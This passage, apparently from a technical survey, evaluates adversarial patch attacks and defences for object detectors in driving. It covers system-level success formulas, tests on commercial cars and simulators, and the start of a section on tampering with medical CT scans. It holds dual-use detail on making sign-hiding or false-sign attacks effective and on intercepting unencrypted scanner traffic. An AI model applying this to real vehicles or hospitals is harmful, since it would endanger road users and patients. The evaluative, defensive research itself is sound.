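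PAD's slowness doesn't make it robust either. At 30 seconds per image, 10,000 black-box trials on one photograph would take about three and a half days. Athalye and colleagues note that a defence is no more robust because attacks on it take longer to compute, and someone planning to put up a sticker can wait. PAD also tended to mask people in APDE's printed tests, which an attacker might exploit to hide a pedestrian. PAD's result is best read as meaning that nobody has yet attacked it directly. A tester who wants to rely on it should commission a black-box search and an attack that uses a smooth approximation of the steps that block gradients.

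### A different detector for every frame

AdROD, which Wu and colleagues published in August 2026, tries to deprive the attacker of a fixed target. It starts with an ordinary YOLO model. A second network, called a hypernetwork, turns random numbers into small changes to the model's weights:

$$\Theta' = \Theta + BA$$

Here $\Theta$ is a layer's original weight matrix, and $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices that the hypernetwork generates. Generating these takes about 10 million parameters, compared with 635 million for whole layers. The same random numbers determine how the software shuffles the pixels within each 4 × 4 block of the image, and each generated detector learns to process images shuffled in its own way. AdROD trains only on unattacked images.

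An ensemble needs both varied weights and shuffling. SysAdv, a 2023 attack on stop signs, succeeded 70.5% of the time against an ensemble with neither, 61.3% with varied weights alone, 49.8% with shuffling alone and 19.5% with both.

AdROD has two modes. AdROD-I runs ten generated detectors on every frame and accepts their confident boxes. Because a patch tends to fool some detectors and not others, it also accepts the ten less confident boxes on which the detectors disagree most. It then adds the boxes from the original model. AdROD-II normally runs only the original model and tracks each object. If an object vanishes abruptly for three frames, AdROD-II runs generated detectors one at a time until one finds it again.

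The table gives success rates for some of the patches that Wu and colleagues added digitally to photographs. The adversarially trained model was trained on stop signs with patches.

| Target and patch | No defence | SAC | Adversarial training | AdROD-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, SysAdv | 72.8% | 72.8% | 19.0% | 19.5% |
| Stop sign, smoother SysAdv | 37.5% | 37.5% | 9.3% | 15.3% |
| Person, rectangular patch | 68.5% | 63.5% | 67.6% | 17.2% |
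| Traffic light, wide patch | 72.9% | 13.1% | 48.3% | 20.2% |
| Car, freely placed patch | 86.8% | 53.4% | 50.4% | 28.8% |

Adversarial training was slightly better on the objects it covered and much worse on people. AdROD-I was never far from the best result, and it lowered clean mAP at 0.5 only from 56.2% to 54.1%. But these patches were all designed for the undefended model, so the figures for AdROD, like those for APDE, are upper limits on robustness.

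AdROD-I takes about 13 times as long per frame as YOLO alone. AdROD-II takes 1.03 times as long when nothing is wrong. In the outdoor attack it averaged 5.1 times as long, or 13.9 frames per second, which meets the 100-millisecond deadline that Wu and colleagues cite for driving. In the worst case, AdROD-II has to run all ten detectors, and a frame takes about 0.2 seconds on the same computer, about twice the deadline. A timing test should therefore include an attack that is hard for the defence to undo.

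The researchers fixed a printed SysAdv patch to a stop sign on a private road and approached it from 20 metres. Without a defence, the patch had no effect beyond 12 metres, but it hid the sign in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres and in every frame between 8 and 4 metres. Over the whole approach, the patch succeeded in 2.5% of frames with AdROD-I and 5.8% with AdROD-II.

A third party's test was less favourable. With a wider-angle camera on a vehicle travelling at 20 km/h, two versions of the patch succeeded in 76% and 72% of frames without a defence, 31% and 22% with AdROD-I, and about 34% with AdROD-II. The published rates match counts out of 29 and 32 frames, which suggests about three seconds of video for each version. The sample is small, but these higher rates are a reason not to quote the 2.5% by itself.

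AdROD-II also has a known gap. Its extra detectors start only when it loses track of a sign, so they never start if the patch already works when the sign first comes into view.

### Averaging over the detectors

An attacker can't predict the random numbers for the next frame, but may know how AdROD generates detectors from them. They could then generate sample detectors and look for a patch that works on average. Athalye and colleagues used the same idea against a classifier defence that randomly resized and padded each image. The defence's developers had dismissed attacks over a wider range of random choices as computationally impossible, and the strongest attack they tested left accuracy at 32.8%. Athalye and colleagues' attack averaged over the random choices and reduced accuracy to zero, even when an attack counted as successful only if the classifier was wrong all ten times. Fresh randomness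 in every frame is therefore not much protection by itself.

Wu and colleagues tried this attack on AdROD-I, averaging over the original model and either two or ten sample detectors.

| What the attacker knows | Success on undefended YOLO (2 / 10 samples) | Success on AdROD-I (2 / 10 samples) |
|---|---|---|
| The original model only, no averaging | 72.8% | 19.5% |
| Also some past detectors | 62.5% / 32.6% | 24.1% / 18.4% |
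| Instead, the hypernetwork and how it draws random numbers | 62.1% / 22.2% | 25.7% / 15.3% |
| All of these | 62.8% / 23.4% | 24.5% / 16.9% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that AdROD remains robust, since the best attack succeeded only 25.7% of the time. They say the attack was weaker with ten samples because it is difficult to find one patch that fools so many detectors. However, the table also shows a version of the first warning sign. With ten samples, an attacker who knew the hypernetwork did worse than one who knew only the original model. The better-informed attacker could have used the other's patch, so the search evidently missed patches that were available.

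The hypernetwork attack probably fell short because it became worse at fooling the original model as it averaged over more detectors, even though the averaging seemed to help against the generated detectors. AdROD-I keeps nearly every box that the original model finds, so a patch has to fool both that model and the generated detectors. The patch made without averaging fooled the original model 72.8% of the time and AdROD-I 19.5% of the time, so it also fooled the generated detectors in roughly 27% of the cases where it fooled the original. For the hypernetwork attacker, that share was 41% with two samples and 69% with ten.

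A patch that kept both the 62% success rate against the original model and the 69% rate against the rest would beat AdROD-I about 43% of the time. Nobody has shown that such a patch exists, and the 69% may be inflated because the few signs still hidden from the original model were probably the easiest to hide. The attacks on the earlier classifier defences also used faint noise over the whole image, which gives an attacker more room than a patch does. Still, 25.7% is only a lower bound on the success rate an averaging attacker can achieve. A further test should give the original model more weight in the objective, run the search for longer from several starting points, and check the patch on newly generated detectors.

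Wu and colleagues also added a term to the attack meant to make the sample detectors agree, so that AdROD-I would not detect a disagreement. This lowered the attack's success rate at every setting they tried. An attacker would leave the term out, so the result is not further evidence for AdROD.

### How masking can give a guarantee

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated class can succeed on certain objects. The proof also covers adaptive attacks, because it doesn't depend on how the attacker chose the patch. APDE includes two such defences, both against hiding attacks that use a single patch.

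DetectorGuard runs an ordinary detector alongside a separate map of where objects seem to be. Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *DetectorGuard*, build the map from features that each see only a small square of the image, so a patch can corrupt only a few of them. Along one side of the image, the number is at most

$$\left\lceil \frac{p+r-1}{s} \right\rceil$$

where $p$ is the patch's width, $r$ is the width of the square that each feature sees and $s$ is the spacing between squares, all in pixels. With a 32-pixel patch, 33-pixel squares and a spacing of 8, that is 8 features out of about 52 on a 416-pixel image. If the map shows an object where the detector has no box, DetectorGuard raises an alert. For a certified object, the guarantee is that the system either detects part of it or raises an alert. It doesn't promise the right label.

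ObjectSeeker gives a stronger guarantee, without alerts, by covering up the patch. Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, set out the argument in these steps:

1. Draw 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. For each line, black out one side and then the other, which gives 120 masked images.
2. A patch that doesn't cross a given line lies entirely on one side of it. At least one masked image therefore contains no trace of the patch, even though the defence doesn't know where the patch is.
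3. Run an ordinary detector on every masked image. The attacker has no influence over what it finds in the patch-free ones.
4. Combine these boxes with those from the original image. Drop a masked-image box only if a box of the same class from the original image covers more than 60% of it, and merge the similar boxes that remain.

The last step removes duplicates without letting the attacker delete a good box. Suppose a box $b_m$ from a patch-free image overlaps the true box $b$. The final output then certainly includes a box of the right class that covers more than a share $T$ of the object if

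$$\frac{0.6\,|b_m| - |b_m\setminus b|}{|b|} > T$$

where $|\cdot|$ is area and $b_m\setminus b$ is the part of $b_m$ outside the true box. Take the earlier pedestrian, 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, with a sticker near the knees. With the lower part of the image blacked out, the detector finds the top 60 pixels, so $b_m$ covers 2,400 pixels, all inside the true box. The left side is 0.6 × 2,400 / 4,000 = 0.36, and the output must cover more than 36% of the pedestrian, whatever is on the sticker. The tester repeats the calculation for every position that the patch could occupy, and certifies the pedestrian only if all of them pass.

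Certified recall is the share of all true objects that pass this check. The figures below are for a square patch covering 1% of the image, and all use the same YOLO-type detector. Xiang and colleagues set the detector to find 80% of objects in unattacked PASCAL VOC images and 60% in unattacked COCO images.

| Patch position | DetectorGuard, VOC | ObjectSeeker, VOC | DetectorGuard, COCO | ObjectSeeker, COCO |
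|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 32.7% | 58.9% | 13.7% | 41.5% |
| Close to it | 25.1% | 46.7% | 8.0% | 28.8% |
| On it | 12.0% | 18.0% | 3.0% | 15.5% |

ObjectSeeker therefore guarantees detection of fewer than one in five objects when the sticker is on the object itself. This is partly because 47% of COCO objects are smaller than the patch, which can cover them completely. The guarantee is also weak. With $T$ set to zero, as in these figures, any overlap counts, even from a box around the whole image. A variant of ObjectSeeker guarantees an IoU of 0.5, but only for patches far from the object, and it certifies about half of the VOC objects.

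Enlarging the patch to as much as 10% of the image hardly changes certified recall when the patch is off the object but lowers it when the patch is on it. A second patch is a bigger problem because the defence has to try pairs of masks. Forty masks make up to 820 different pairs and 11,480 triples, each needing its own run of the detector. The single-patch version already took 97 times as long as plain YOLO in Wu and colleagues' test, although Xiang and colleagues reached 25 frames per second with eight graphics cards and other optimisations. With two patches of 0.5% each, certified recall on VOC was 51.7% when the patches were far from the object and 5.1% when they were on it. These figures are estimates rather than full certificates because they come from 200 images and a small sample of the possible positions.

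APDE compared both certified defences with the empirical ones on stored T-SEA patches. The figures are average precision (AP) for detecting people. Zheng and colleagues report no figures for the certified defences with three patches.

| Defence | YOLOv3, 1 / 2 / 3 patches | Faster R-CNN, 1 / 2 / 3 patches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2% / 29.8% / 27.1% | 43.7% / 41.0% / 36.5% |
| DetectorGuard | 68.5% / 68.3% / – | 70.6% / 70.0% / – |
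| ObjectSeeker | 69.2% / 68.9% / – | 71.5% / 71.0% / – |
| PAD | 86.6% / 80.2% / 81.3% | 84.7% / 81.3% / 80.9% |
| NutNet | 87.4% / 84.0% / 82.1% | 86.1% / 83.6% / 81.4% |

NutNet scores well above ObjectSeeker, but both scores come from a stored attack, so they are only upper limits on performance against an adaptive attacker. Such an attacker might keep lowering NutNet's AP because it has no guaranteed minimum, whereas ObjectSeeker's certified objects stay detected. A fair report on a certified defence gives its certified recall as a lower limit and its result under the best attack as an upper limit. These limits are probably far apart for ObjectSeeker when the patch is on the object.

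### Certificates and natural-looking attacks

A patch certificate holds regardless of what the patch looks like, because the proof allows any pixel values inside it. The same guarantee covers coloured noise, a picture of a dog and a convincing rust stain, which makes certificates attractive against natural-looking attacks. They are also stricter than necessary, because the proof allows for colours that no printer could produce.

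The certificate applies only to changes within the region that the proof assumed. If a pedestrian fills 10% of the frame and a patterned shirt covers half of their body, the patch is 5% of the image, so a certificate for 1% doesn't cover it. It also doesn't cover a repainted car, a tinted film over a whole sign or a second sticker on the other side of the road. Natural-looking attacks often take these forms, since large patterns are ordinary on clothes and vehicles. A tester should compare the certificate's assumed region with the "Access" entry in the threat specification before crediting the defence with it.

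Neither certificate protects against the false stop sign specified earlier. Both guarantees cover only objects that are really there, and both defences pass on the boxes their ordinary detector reports. If that detector labels the poster as a stop sign, the false detection reaches the car.

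## From missed detections to what the vehicle does

In a typical automated car, the detector's bounding boxes pass through tracking, memory, fusion with other sensors and planning before a controller brakes or steers. Each stage can cancel or prolong an error, such as a missed pedestrian or a false stop sign in one camera frame. An attack's success against the detector can therefore be a poor guide to system-level success, meaning the attack's effect on what the car does.

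### Between the detector and the brakes

A tracker links the boxes in successive frames into one object. It typically starts a track after a set number of consecutive detections and deletes it after a set number of consecutive misses. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) gives these numbers as 4 and 6 for Baidu's Apollo driving software. At 20 frames per second, a sticker would have to hide a sign for 0.3 seconds without a break before Apollo deleted its track. Some trackers delete a track only after 40 misses, or 2 seconds. The same rules prolong false objects, because once Apollo has detected one in four consecutive frames, it keeps the track until six consecutive misses. AdvRoad's posters worked over a stretch of road that a car at 50 km/h crosses in about 0.2 seconds, or four frames, which is barely enough to start a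 track in Apollo.

Fusion combines the camera with other sensors, such as lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The rule for combining the sensors determines which errors fusion removes. Suppose a patch hides a van from the camera in half of the frames, and the lidar independently misses the van in a tenth. A car that accepts an obstacle from either sensor misses the van in 0.5 × 0.1 = 5% of frames, while a car that requires both sensors to agree misses it in 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 55%. Requiring agreement is safer when the van is only a picture on a poster, because the lidar detects no van there.

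Attackers can also deceive lidar. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), an array of six mirrors created a phantom obstacle in the lidar data of a real autonomous vehicle travelling at 8 km/h. The planner issued a stop command in every successful attack, sometimes so late that it was an emergency stop. The planner worked as designed, but its response to the sensor error created a hazard for anyone driving behind.

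Planning also determines when an error matters. A car travelling at speed $v$ and braking at a constant rate $a$ needs a distance of

$$d_{\text{brake}} = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 30 mph (13.4 metres per second), that is 15 metres with hard braking at 6 m/s² and 26 metres with gentler braking at 3.4 m/s². A hiding attack has to work before the car reaches this distance. The printed patch in AdROD's road test had no effect beyond 12 metres, so a car approaching at 30 mph would normally have started braking before the patch did anything.

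### Hiding signs from four commercial cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested how much of this matters in cars people can buy. They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the US, and labelled them C1 to C4 to keep the manufacturers anonymous. C1 displays stop signs, C3 and C4 display speed limits, and C2 displays both.

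The researchers chose three hiding attacks that had already transferred between models in physical tests: RP2 from 2018, SIB from 2019 and FTE from 2022. They had to rebuild the attacks because nobody had published the code, and they made each one on two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. That gave six designs each for a stop sign and a 25 mph sign. With five combinations of car and sign, there were 30 tests, and the researchers drove each one three times. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or when passing a speed limit sign.

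Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations failed in all three runs. The other two, RP2 made on Faster R-CNN and SIB made on YOLOv5, hid the stop sign from C2 every time. The success rate was 6.67%, against an average of 51.6% for transfer attacks in the original papers (18.9% for RP2, 46.1% for SIB and 89.8% for FTE). FTE, which had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its own paper, failed against all four cars.

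The two averages measure slightly different things, because papers on sign attacks generally count the share of frames in which the detector misses the sign, whereas the test of the four cars counted whole drives. The 6.67% is also an average over five functions. C2's stop-sign function failed against a third of the designs, and the other four failed against none. An attacker targeting C2 can rent the same model, try all six designs and keep one that works.

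The researchers drove only at 5 mph, on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons. They did three runs per combination, which is too few to rule out a substantial success rate. They estimate that the results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the US in 2023. That estimate is generous, because it counts every car sold by five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four brands.

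### How long a car remembers a sign

Wang, Xie and colleagues suspected that the cars were storing signs. To check, they parked each car, displayed a sign at the roadside for one or three seconds, hid it, waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds and then drove past the empty spot. C2, C3 and C4 behaved as though the sign were still there in every run, even when it had been visible for one second and hidden for a minute. C1 never did. The researchers call this storage spatial memorisation, because the car clears the sign only when it passes the sign's position, however long that takes.

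Memorisation makes hiding a sign harder, because the car needs only one clear view to store it. Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that this may be a major reason the attacks did so badly, but comparing their two tests makes that less certain.

| Car and sign | Designs that hid the sign | Did the car remember the sign? |
|---|---|---|
| C1, stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| C2, stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| C2, 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |
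| C3, 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4, 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Memorisation can't explain why C1 resisted every attack, because C1 was the only car without it. C2 had memorisation and was still the only car that failed. Differences between the cars' detectors may matter at least as much, but the researchers couldn't examine them.

### SysHA and SysAA

Few laboratories can test a fleet of cars, so Wang, Xie and colleagues derived formulas that estimate system-level success from ordinary detector tests. Let $d$ be the distance over which the detector can find an unattacked sign. The tester divides this distance into $n$ equal stretches and measures $f_i$, the share of frames in stretch $i$ in which the attack works. A car travelling at speed $v$ that needs time $t$ to memorise a sign covers a distance $vt$ in that time, so it gets $d/(vt)$ chances to memorise the sign as it approaches, or $d/(nvt)$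 in each stretch.

A hiding attack has to succeed at every one of these chances. The probability that several independent events all happen is the product of their probabilities, so

$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(f_i\big)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}$$

An appearing attack needs to succeed only once, after which the car stores the false sign. It fails only if it fails at every chance. The probability of that is again a product, and success is its complement:

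$$\text{SysAA} = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1-f_i\big)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}$$

If an attack has an independent 50% chance of success in each of five frames, it hides an object in all five $0.5^5$ = 3.1% of the time and makes a false object appear in at least one 1 − 0.031 = 96.9% of the time. Averaging the frames would give 50% for both.

The formulas can reverse a ranking based on frames. The SIB paper's hiding attack looks stronger than its appearing attack when judged by frames, but when Wang, Xie and colleagues tested both on models other than the one used to make them, SysHA was 12.4% and SysAA was 64.2%. The formulas can also show that a refinement hardly matters. One design feature raised an appearing attack's frame-level success from under 70% to over 80%, but raised SysAA only from 98.2% to 100%.

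### RP2 worked through

RP2's stop-sign patch, made for and tested on YOLOv2, shows how the formula works and why it needs a clean baseline. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign. The figures without the patch come from the 2023 study by Wang, Luo and colleagues, which also reports the same measurements with the patch. The nearest stretch in that study started 4 metres from the sign.

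| Distance | Missed with the patch | Missed without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 0% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 0% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 28.7% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 68.7% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 56.8% | 49.6% |

Take a speed of 30 mph and a memory time of 0.5 seconds. The car covers 6.7 metres in that time, so 30 metres contains about 4.5 chances, or 0.75 in each of the six stretches. The six rates multiply to 0.0065, and

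$$\text{SysHA} = 0.0065^{\,0.75} \approx 2.3\%$$

The paper's own figure of 6.6% is an average over three speeds and over memory times from 0.05 to 1 second. The result depends heavily on the memory time $t$. The same calculation gives 15% when $t$ is 1 second and practically zero when $t$ is 0.1 seconds. Nobody has measured the memory time beyond establishing that one second is enough, so a tester should report SysHA over a range of memory times, or measure the car's own memory time by showing it a sign for shorter and shorter periods.

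The 56.8% includes misses that would have happened without the patch, as the last column of the table shows. YOLOv2 never found the sign beyond 20 metres, with or without the patch, and did slightly better with the patch between 10 and 20 metres. The patch increased misses only in the last 10 metres, and it raised the overall miss rate by about 7 points. SysHA is less sensitive to the misses that happen anyway. Leaving out everything beyond 20 metres lowers the average to 35.3% but leaves SysHA at 2.3%, because the omitted rates are all 100% and multiplying by 100% changes nothing.

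### Are the chances independent?

Both formulas assume that each chance is independent of the others. But the same print, light and camera angle last for a whole approach, so a patch that works at 20 metres may be more likely to work at 15. If the outcomes were perfectly correlated, hiding would succeed as often as it does in the stretch where it works least often, which is 10% for RP2 instead of 2.3%. With five chances at 50%, hiding and appearing would each succeed half of the time.

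The formulas also use the per-frame rate as the probability for a whole memory period. At 20 frames per second, half a second contains ten frames. If the sign is visible in five of them, whether the car memorises it depends on a rule that outsiders don't know.

The tests of the four cars give some evidence that the outcomes of separate drives are not independent. For the three hiding attacks on six unfamiliar detectors, SysHA averaged 12.6%, which Wang, Xie and colleagues consider similar to what they saw on the cars. If every drive had an independent 12.6% chance of success, about ten of the 30 combinations should have produced both successes and failures, but none did. Success seems to depend mainly on the pairing of patch and car, and little on chance in each drive.

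The two successful patches support the same conclusion. At 5 mph, a car takes 22 seconds to cover the 50 metres to the sign, which gives it about 45 chances to detect the sign with a memory time of 0.5 seconds. If those chances were independent, a patch would need a 98.5% probability of hiding the sign at each one to succeed on half of the drives. So either the two patches hid the sign from C2 almost perfectly, or the chances were strongly linked. The low speed also means the test may have understated how well patches hide signs on real roads, where faster cars get fewer chances to detect them.

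Even if results in different stretches aren't independent, appearing is at least as easy as hiding when the two attacks have the same rates. This is because hiding can't succeed more often overall than it does in its worst stretch, while appearing can't succeed less often than it does in its best. The gap may be much smaller than the one between 3.1% and 96.9%, however. To measure it, a tester can record the stretches in which the attack succeeded on each drive, then compare the share of drives in which it succeeded in every stretch with the product of the separate rates.

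### Stop signs in a simulated car

The 2023 study was the first to measure how hiding attacks on stop signs affect a complete driving system. Wang, Luo and colleagues printed five patched signs, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4 and measured how often four detectors found them. They then drove a simulated car at 25, 30 and 35 mph, ten times at each speed, and randomly deleted its stop-sign detections at the measured miss rates. The patches hid the sign in about 45% of frames on average, but the simulated car never ran a stop sign.

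The patches worked at the wrong distances to prevent braking. At 30 mph the car had to start braking 15 metres from the sign, and the detector still found one of the signs in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. SysAdv, the researchers' own attack, concentrates on distances farther from the sign than the braking point and gives each apparent size of the sign the weight it would have in a real approach.

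| Attack and detector | Frames missed, all distances | Frames missed, critical distances | Stop signs run |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 71.2% → 87.8% | 33.1% → 84.6% | 0% → 100% at 25 mph |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 53.3% → 70.4% | 33.8% → 65.6% | 0% → 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 41.0% → 62.3% | 26.6% → 57.4% | 0% → 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30, 100% at 35 |

In each cell, the figure before the arrow is for the original attack and the figure after it is for SysAdv. The table covers only speeds at which the car reliably stopped for an unattacked sign. A frame count can be a poor guide to what the vehicle does. For FTE on YOLOv5, the overall frame-level rate rose by about half, while violations at 35 mph went from none to all ten runs.

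The zero rate for older attacks held only under some settings. With gentle braking from 35 mph, the original FTE patch made the car run the stop sign in 20% of runs under Apollo's tracking rules and in 50% under those of Autoware, another driving package. With hard braking, both figures were zero. Gentle braking from that speed takes 36 metres, and at that range YOLOv5 detected even an unattacked sign in only about a quarter of frames, so the patch may not have caused all of the failures. An older attack using a patterned T-shirt also led to collisions with a simulated pedestrian in 47% of runs on average, though the study reports no collision rate for an ordinary shirt.

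Random deletion probably made the sign harder to hide than it would be on a real road. If a detector misses half of the frames at random, any given six in a row have only a 1.6% chance of all being misses. On a real road, the glare or angle that causes one miss tends to last for several frames, so a tracker would lose the sign more often.

### False stop signs have to work early

Ma and colleagues ran a closed-loop test of an appearing attack by placing a false stop sign from DiffSign, the poster attack described earlier, in a simulated drive. The car started from ten random positions and stopped every time. It never stopped for a poster from SIB or for the diffusion-generated pictures from NDD, even those that kept the word "STOP".

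SIB's zero is a useful check on SysAA, which Wang, Xie and colleagues put at 87.6% for SIB's appearing attack on the detector it was made for. Ma and colleagues attribute the zero to SIB's poster working only from about 15 metres, which left the car too little time to respond, while DiffSign's worked from 30 metres. SysAA estimates whether a false sign will appear on the dashboard, but the car won't stop if the sign appears too late.

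On the road, Ma and colleagues also used the dashboard display to measure their 97% success against two commercial cars, for a 5 km/h limit and a "children crossing" sign. They moved each car away between drives to clear its memory. Testers of appearing attacks should do the same, because otherwise one success could carry over to later drives and be counted several times.

### Complete driving agents in CARLA

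A test in a simulator isn't necessarily closed-loop. Zhu and colleagues rendered patches onto trucks in CARLA but only ran a detector on sampled images. Chen and colleagues measured errors in the distance to the car ahead on recorded video, so their results don't show whether a car would have braked too late.

In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) ran closed-loop tests on three driving agents from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition. The agents, TCP, NEAT and Rails, date from 2021 and 2022 and steer using cameras without lidar. The attacker knew the neural network's weights but not the rest of the software, and placed a patch on the road surface.

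Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three agents. On TCP, the patch stopped the car in each of three repeats, while a patch of random noise and one made without correcting for the simulator's colours and lighting did not. The researchers had switched off lighting effects on the patch itself, which made the attack easier, and they tested stopping at only one location.

Patches designed to steer the car out of its lane failed, even though they changed the path that the network predicted. TCP and NEAT ignore that path when it points too far from the next GPS waypoint, and a conventional controller then smooths the steering. With TCP's GPS rules turned off, the patch pushed the car out of its lane, but NEAT's controller kept the car on course even with its GPS rules off. TCP's rules alone make steering attacks impossible at 30% or more of the locations in the test town. None of these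 agents had a defence against patches, so a developer who tested a defence on TCP's steering might credit it with protection that the GPS rules already provided.

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) attacked the cameras of two more capable agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, but not their lidar. It simulated three attacks: sound waves that shake the camera's stabiliser and blur the picture, faint digital noise that creates ghost objects, and electromagnetic interference that adds coloured stripes. The experiment shows how camera errors spread through an agent with other sensors, although none of the attacks uses a sticker.

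The CARLA driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. The table gives scores for attacks on every frame, every fourth frame and every eleventh frame.

| Attack | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Blur | 0.1 / 18 / 36 | 1.5 / 26.1 / 70 |
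| Ghost objects, noise limit 4 | 23.4 / 1.1 / 60 | 70 / 70 / 42 |
| Ghost objects, noise limit 8 | 5.4 / 21.6 / 60 | 50 / 35 / 42 |
| Stripes, low severity | 13 / 13 / 60 | 70 / 100 / 60 |
| Stripes, high severity | 0.3 / 100 / 21.6 | 60 / 12.6 / 100 |

Constant blur impaired both agents' driving even though their lidar still worked. When only every eleventh frame was blurred, about twice a second, Transfuser still scored just 36. On a completed route, that score means it hit two vehicles, since each collision multiplies the score by 0.6. Interfuser's score generally fell less, which Sahu and colleagues attribute to a safety controller that restricts its actions. But this caution also made Interfuser so slow that it ran out of time even without an attack.

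Similar scores can hide different driving. Interfuser scored 74.2 without an attack, when it broke no rules but didn't finish, and 70 with blur in every eleventh frame, when it finished but ran a red light. A report should list the offences as well as the score.

The other rows follow no clear pattern. High-severity stripes in every frame stopped Transfuser after about 3 metres, but the same stripes in every fourth frame did no harm. Each score appears to come from one drive along the same 1,130-metre route, so chance may account for much of the variation. The study supports the claim that camera errors can make a drive fail, but not a ranking of the attacks. It also presents a network that correctly labelled all 4,450 test samples as attacked or clean, but the researchers trained it on the same three attacks and didn't connect it to the agents to see whether it improved their driving.

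Some newer planners compute a path directly from images, without an object list. In *Off the Rails* (2026), a patch raised the rate of unsafe times to collision from 4.9% to 22.8% for one such planner, DiffusionDrive. The test used recorded drives, so it shows riskier plans, not actual crashes.

### Small robot cars

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) tested attacks on small physical robot cars that follow a track at 1 to 2 metres per second. The cars steer towards a point that a network picks from images of the track, and they have no object detector. Each attack had ten trials, each with 5 seconds of normal driving and 8 seconds of attack.

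| Attack | Average steering deviation | Change in frame rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018 | – |
| False lane lines from a projector | 0.274 | +4% |
| One-step noise (FGSM) | 0.272 | −21% |
| Ten-step noise (PGD) | 0.419 | −69% |
| Altered steering commands | 0.723 | −0.3% |
| Dropped frames | 0.083 | −75% |

Only the projected lines required no access to the car's software, and they disturbed the steering as much as one-step noise did. The PGD figure may partly reflect a processing delay, because the researchers computed the noise on the car's own computer, which increased processing time by more than 3,000%. A sticker made in advance would cause no such delay. The researchers didn't measure whether the cars left the track or hit anything, so a deviation of 0.274 doesn't directly show how dangerous the attack was.

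### Two readings, and what a defence has to stop

These results can be read as reassuring, because attacks that look strong on single frames mostly fail against whole systems. On the commercial cars, 28 of 30 combinations failed. Trackers, memory and GPS rules, most of which engineers added for other reasons, keep many detection errors from affecting what the vehicle does. A manufacturer could reasonably spend more on these stages than on another patch detector.

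Other evidence suggests that attacks on detectors can still affect what the vehicle does. Two old attacks hid a stop sign from one current car model on every drive, so a low average success rate across models doesn't rule out a model that fails every time. In simulation, SysAdv reached a 100% success rate at some speeds after its designers took braking distance into account, and DiffSign reached 100% with false signs that the detector recognised from farther away. The attacks that failed were mostly designed to fool a detector, so their failure is weak evidence about attacks designed for the whole car.

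For defences, the asymmetry between hiding and appearing matters more than either average. To beat a hiding attack on a car with sign memory, a defence has to restore the sign at one chance to memorise it. To beat an appearing attack, it has to remove the false sign at every chance. Suppose a defence lowers an attack's success from 82% to 44% of frames, and the car gets five independent chances:

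| Success per chance | Hiding (all five) | Appearing (at least one) |
|---|---|---|
| 82% | 37% | more than 99.9% |
| 44% | 1.6% | 94.5% |

The same defence nearly eliminates the hiding attack but hardly affects the appearing attack. If the five chances always succeeded or failed together, both attacks would succeed 44% of the time, so the appearing attack's true success rate is probably between 44% and 94.5%.

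These rates are close to measured ones. DiffSign's false stop signs fooled an undefended YOLOv5 82% of the time in digital tests. Ma and colleagues report rates of 83% with NAPGuard, 58% with SAC and 44% with NutNet, three of the defences in the APDE benchmark. NutNet had the lowest rate of the three, but the detector found only 4% of genuine signs with it, compared with 97% with NAPGuard. A car using NutNet would still respond to many false stop signs and would miss nearly all the real ones.

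## How medical scans can be altered, and whom the changes fool

A radiologist usually looks at a scan before anyone treats the patient, so an attack on a lesion detector often has to fool the radiologist too. Whether it does depends on where in the hospital's network the attacker alters the scan.

### From the scanner to the detector

A CT scanner X-rays the body from many directions and produces a stack of cross-sections. A workstation next to the scanner sends them to a central image store called a PACS (picture archiving and communication system). Radiologists open the scan from the store on their own computers, and detection software can read it from there too. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) mapped where on this path someone could alter a scan. The table follows their map and adds the link to the detector, assuming that the detector reads from the store.

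| Where someone alters the scan | Scans within reach | Who receives the altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner's workstation, or the cable from it to the store | All scans from that scanner | Detector and radiologist |
| Image store | All stored scans | Detector and radiologist |
| Link from the store to the detector | All scans sent for analysis | Detector only |
| Radiologist's computer or viewing program | Scans opened there | Radiologist only |
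| Disc brought from another clinic | One patient's scans | Detector and radiologist |

If an attacker can change only the detector's copy of a scan, the alteration doesn't have to look natural, because nobody sees it. The threat specification for a medical test should therefore state which copies the attacker can change.

Mirsky and colleagues tried one of these routes in a working hospital, with its permission. At night, they took 30 seconds to connect a small computer between a CT scanner and the network. They then intercepted a scan of a medical dummy, which the hospital's systems had sent unencrypted. The software supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations, told them that encryption was not common practice. Hospitals may have improved since 2019, so a tester should check each hospital's network.

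### Who would gain, and whether anyone has tried

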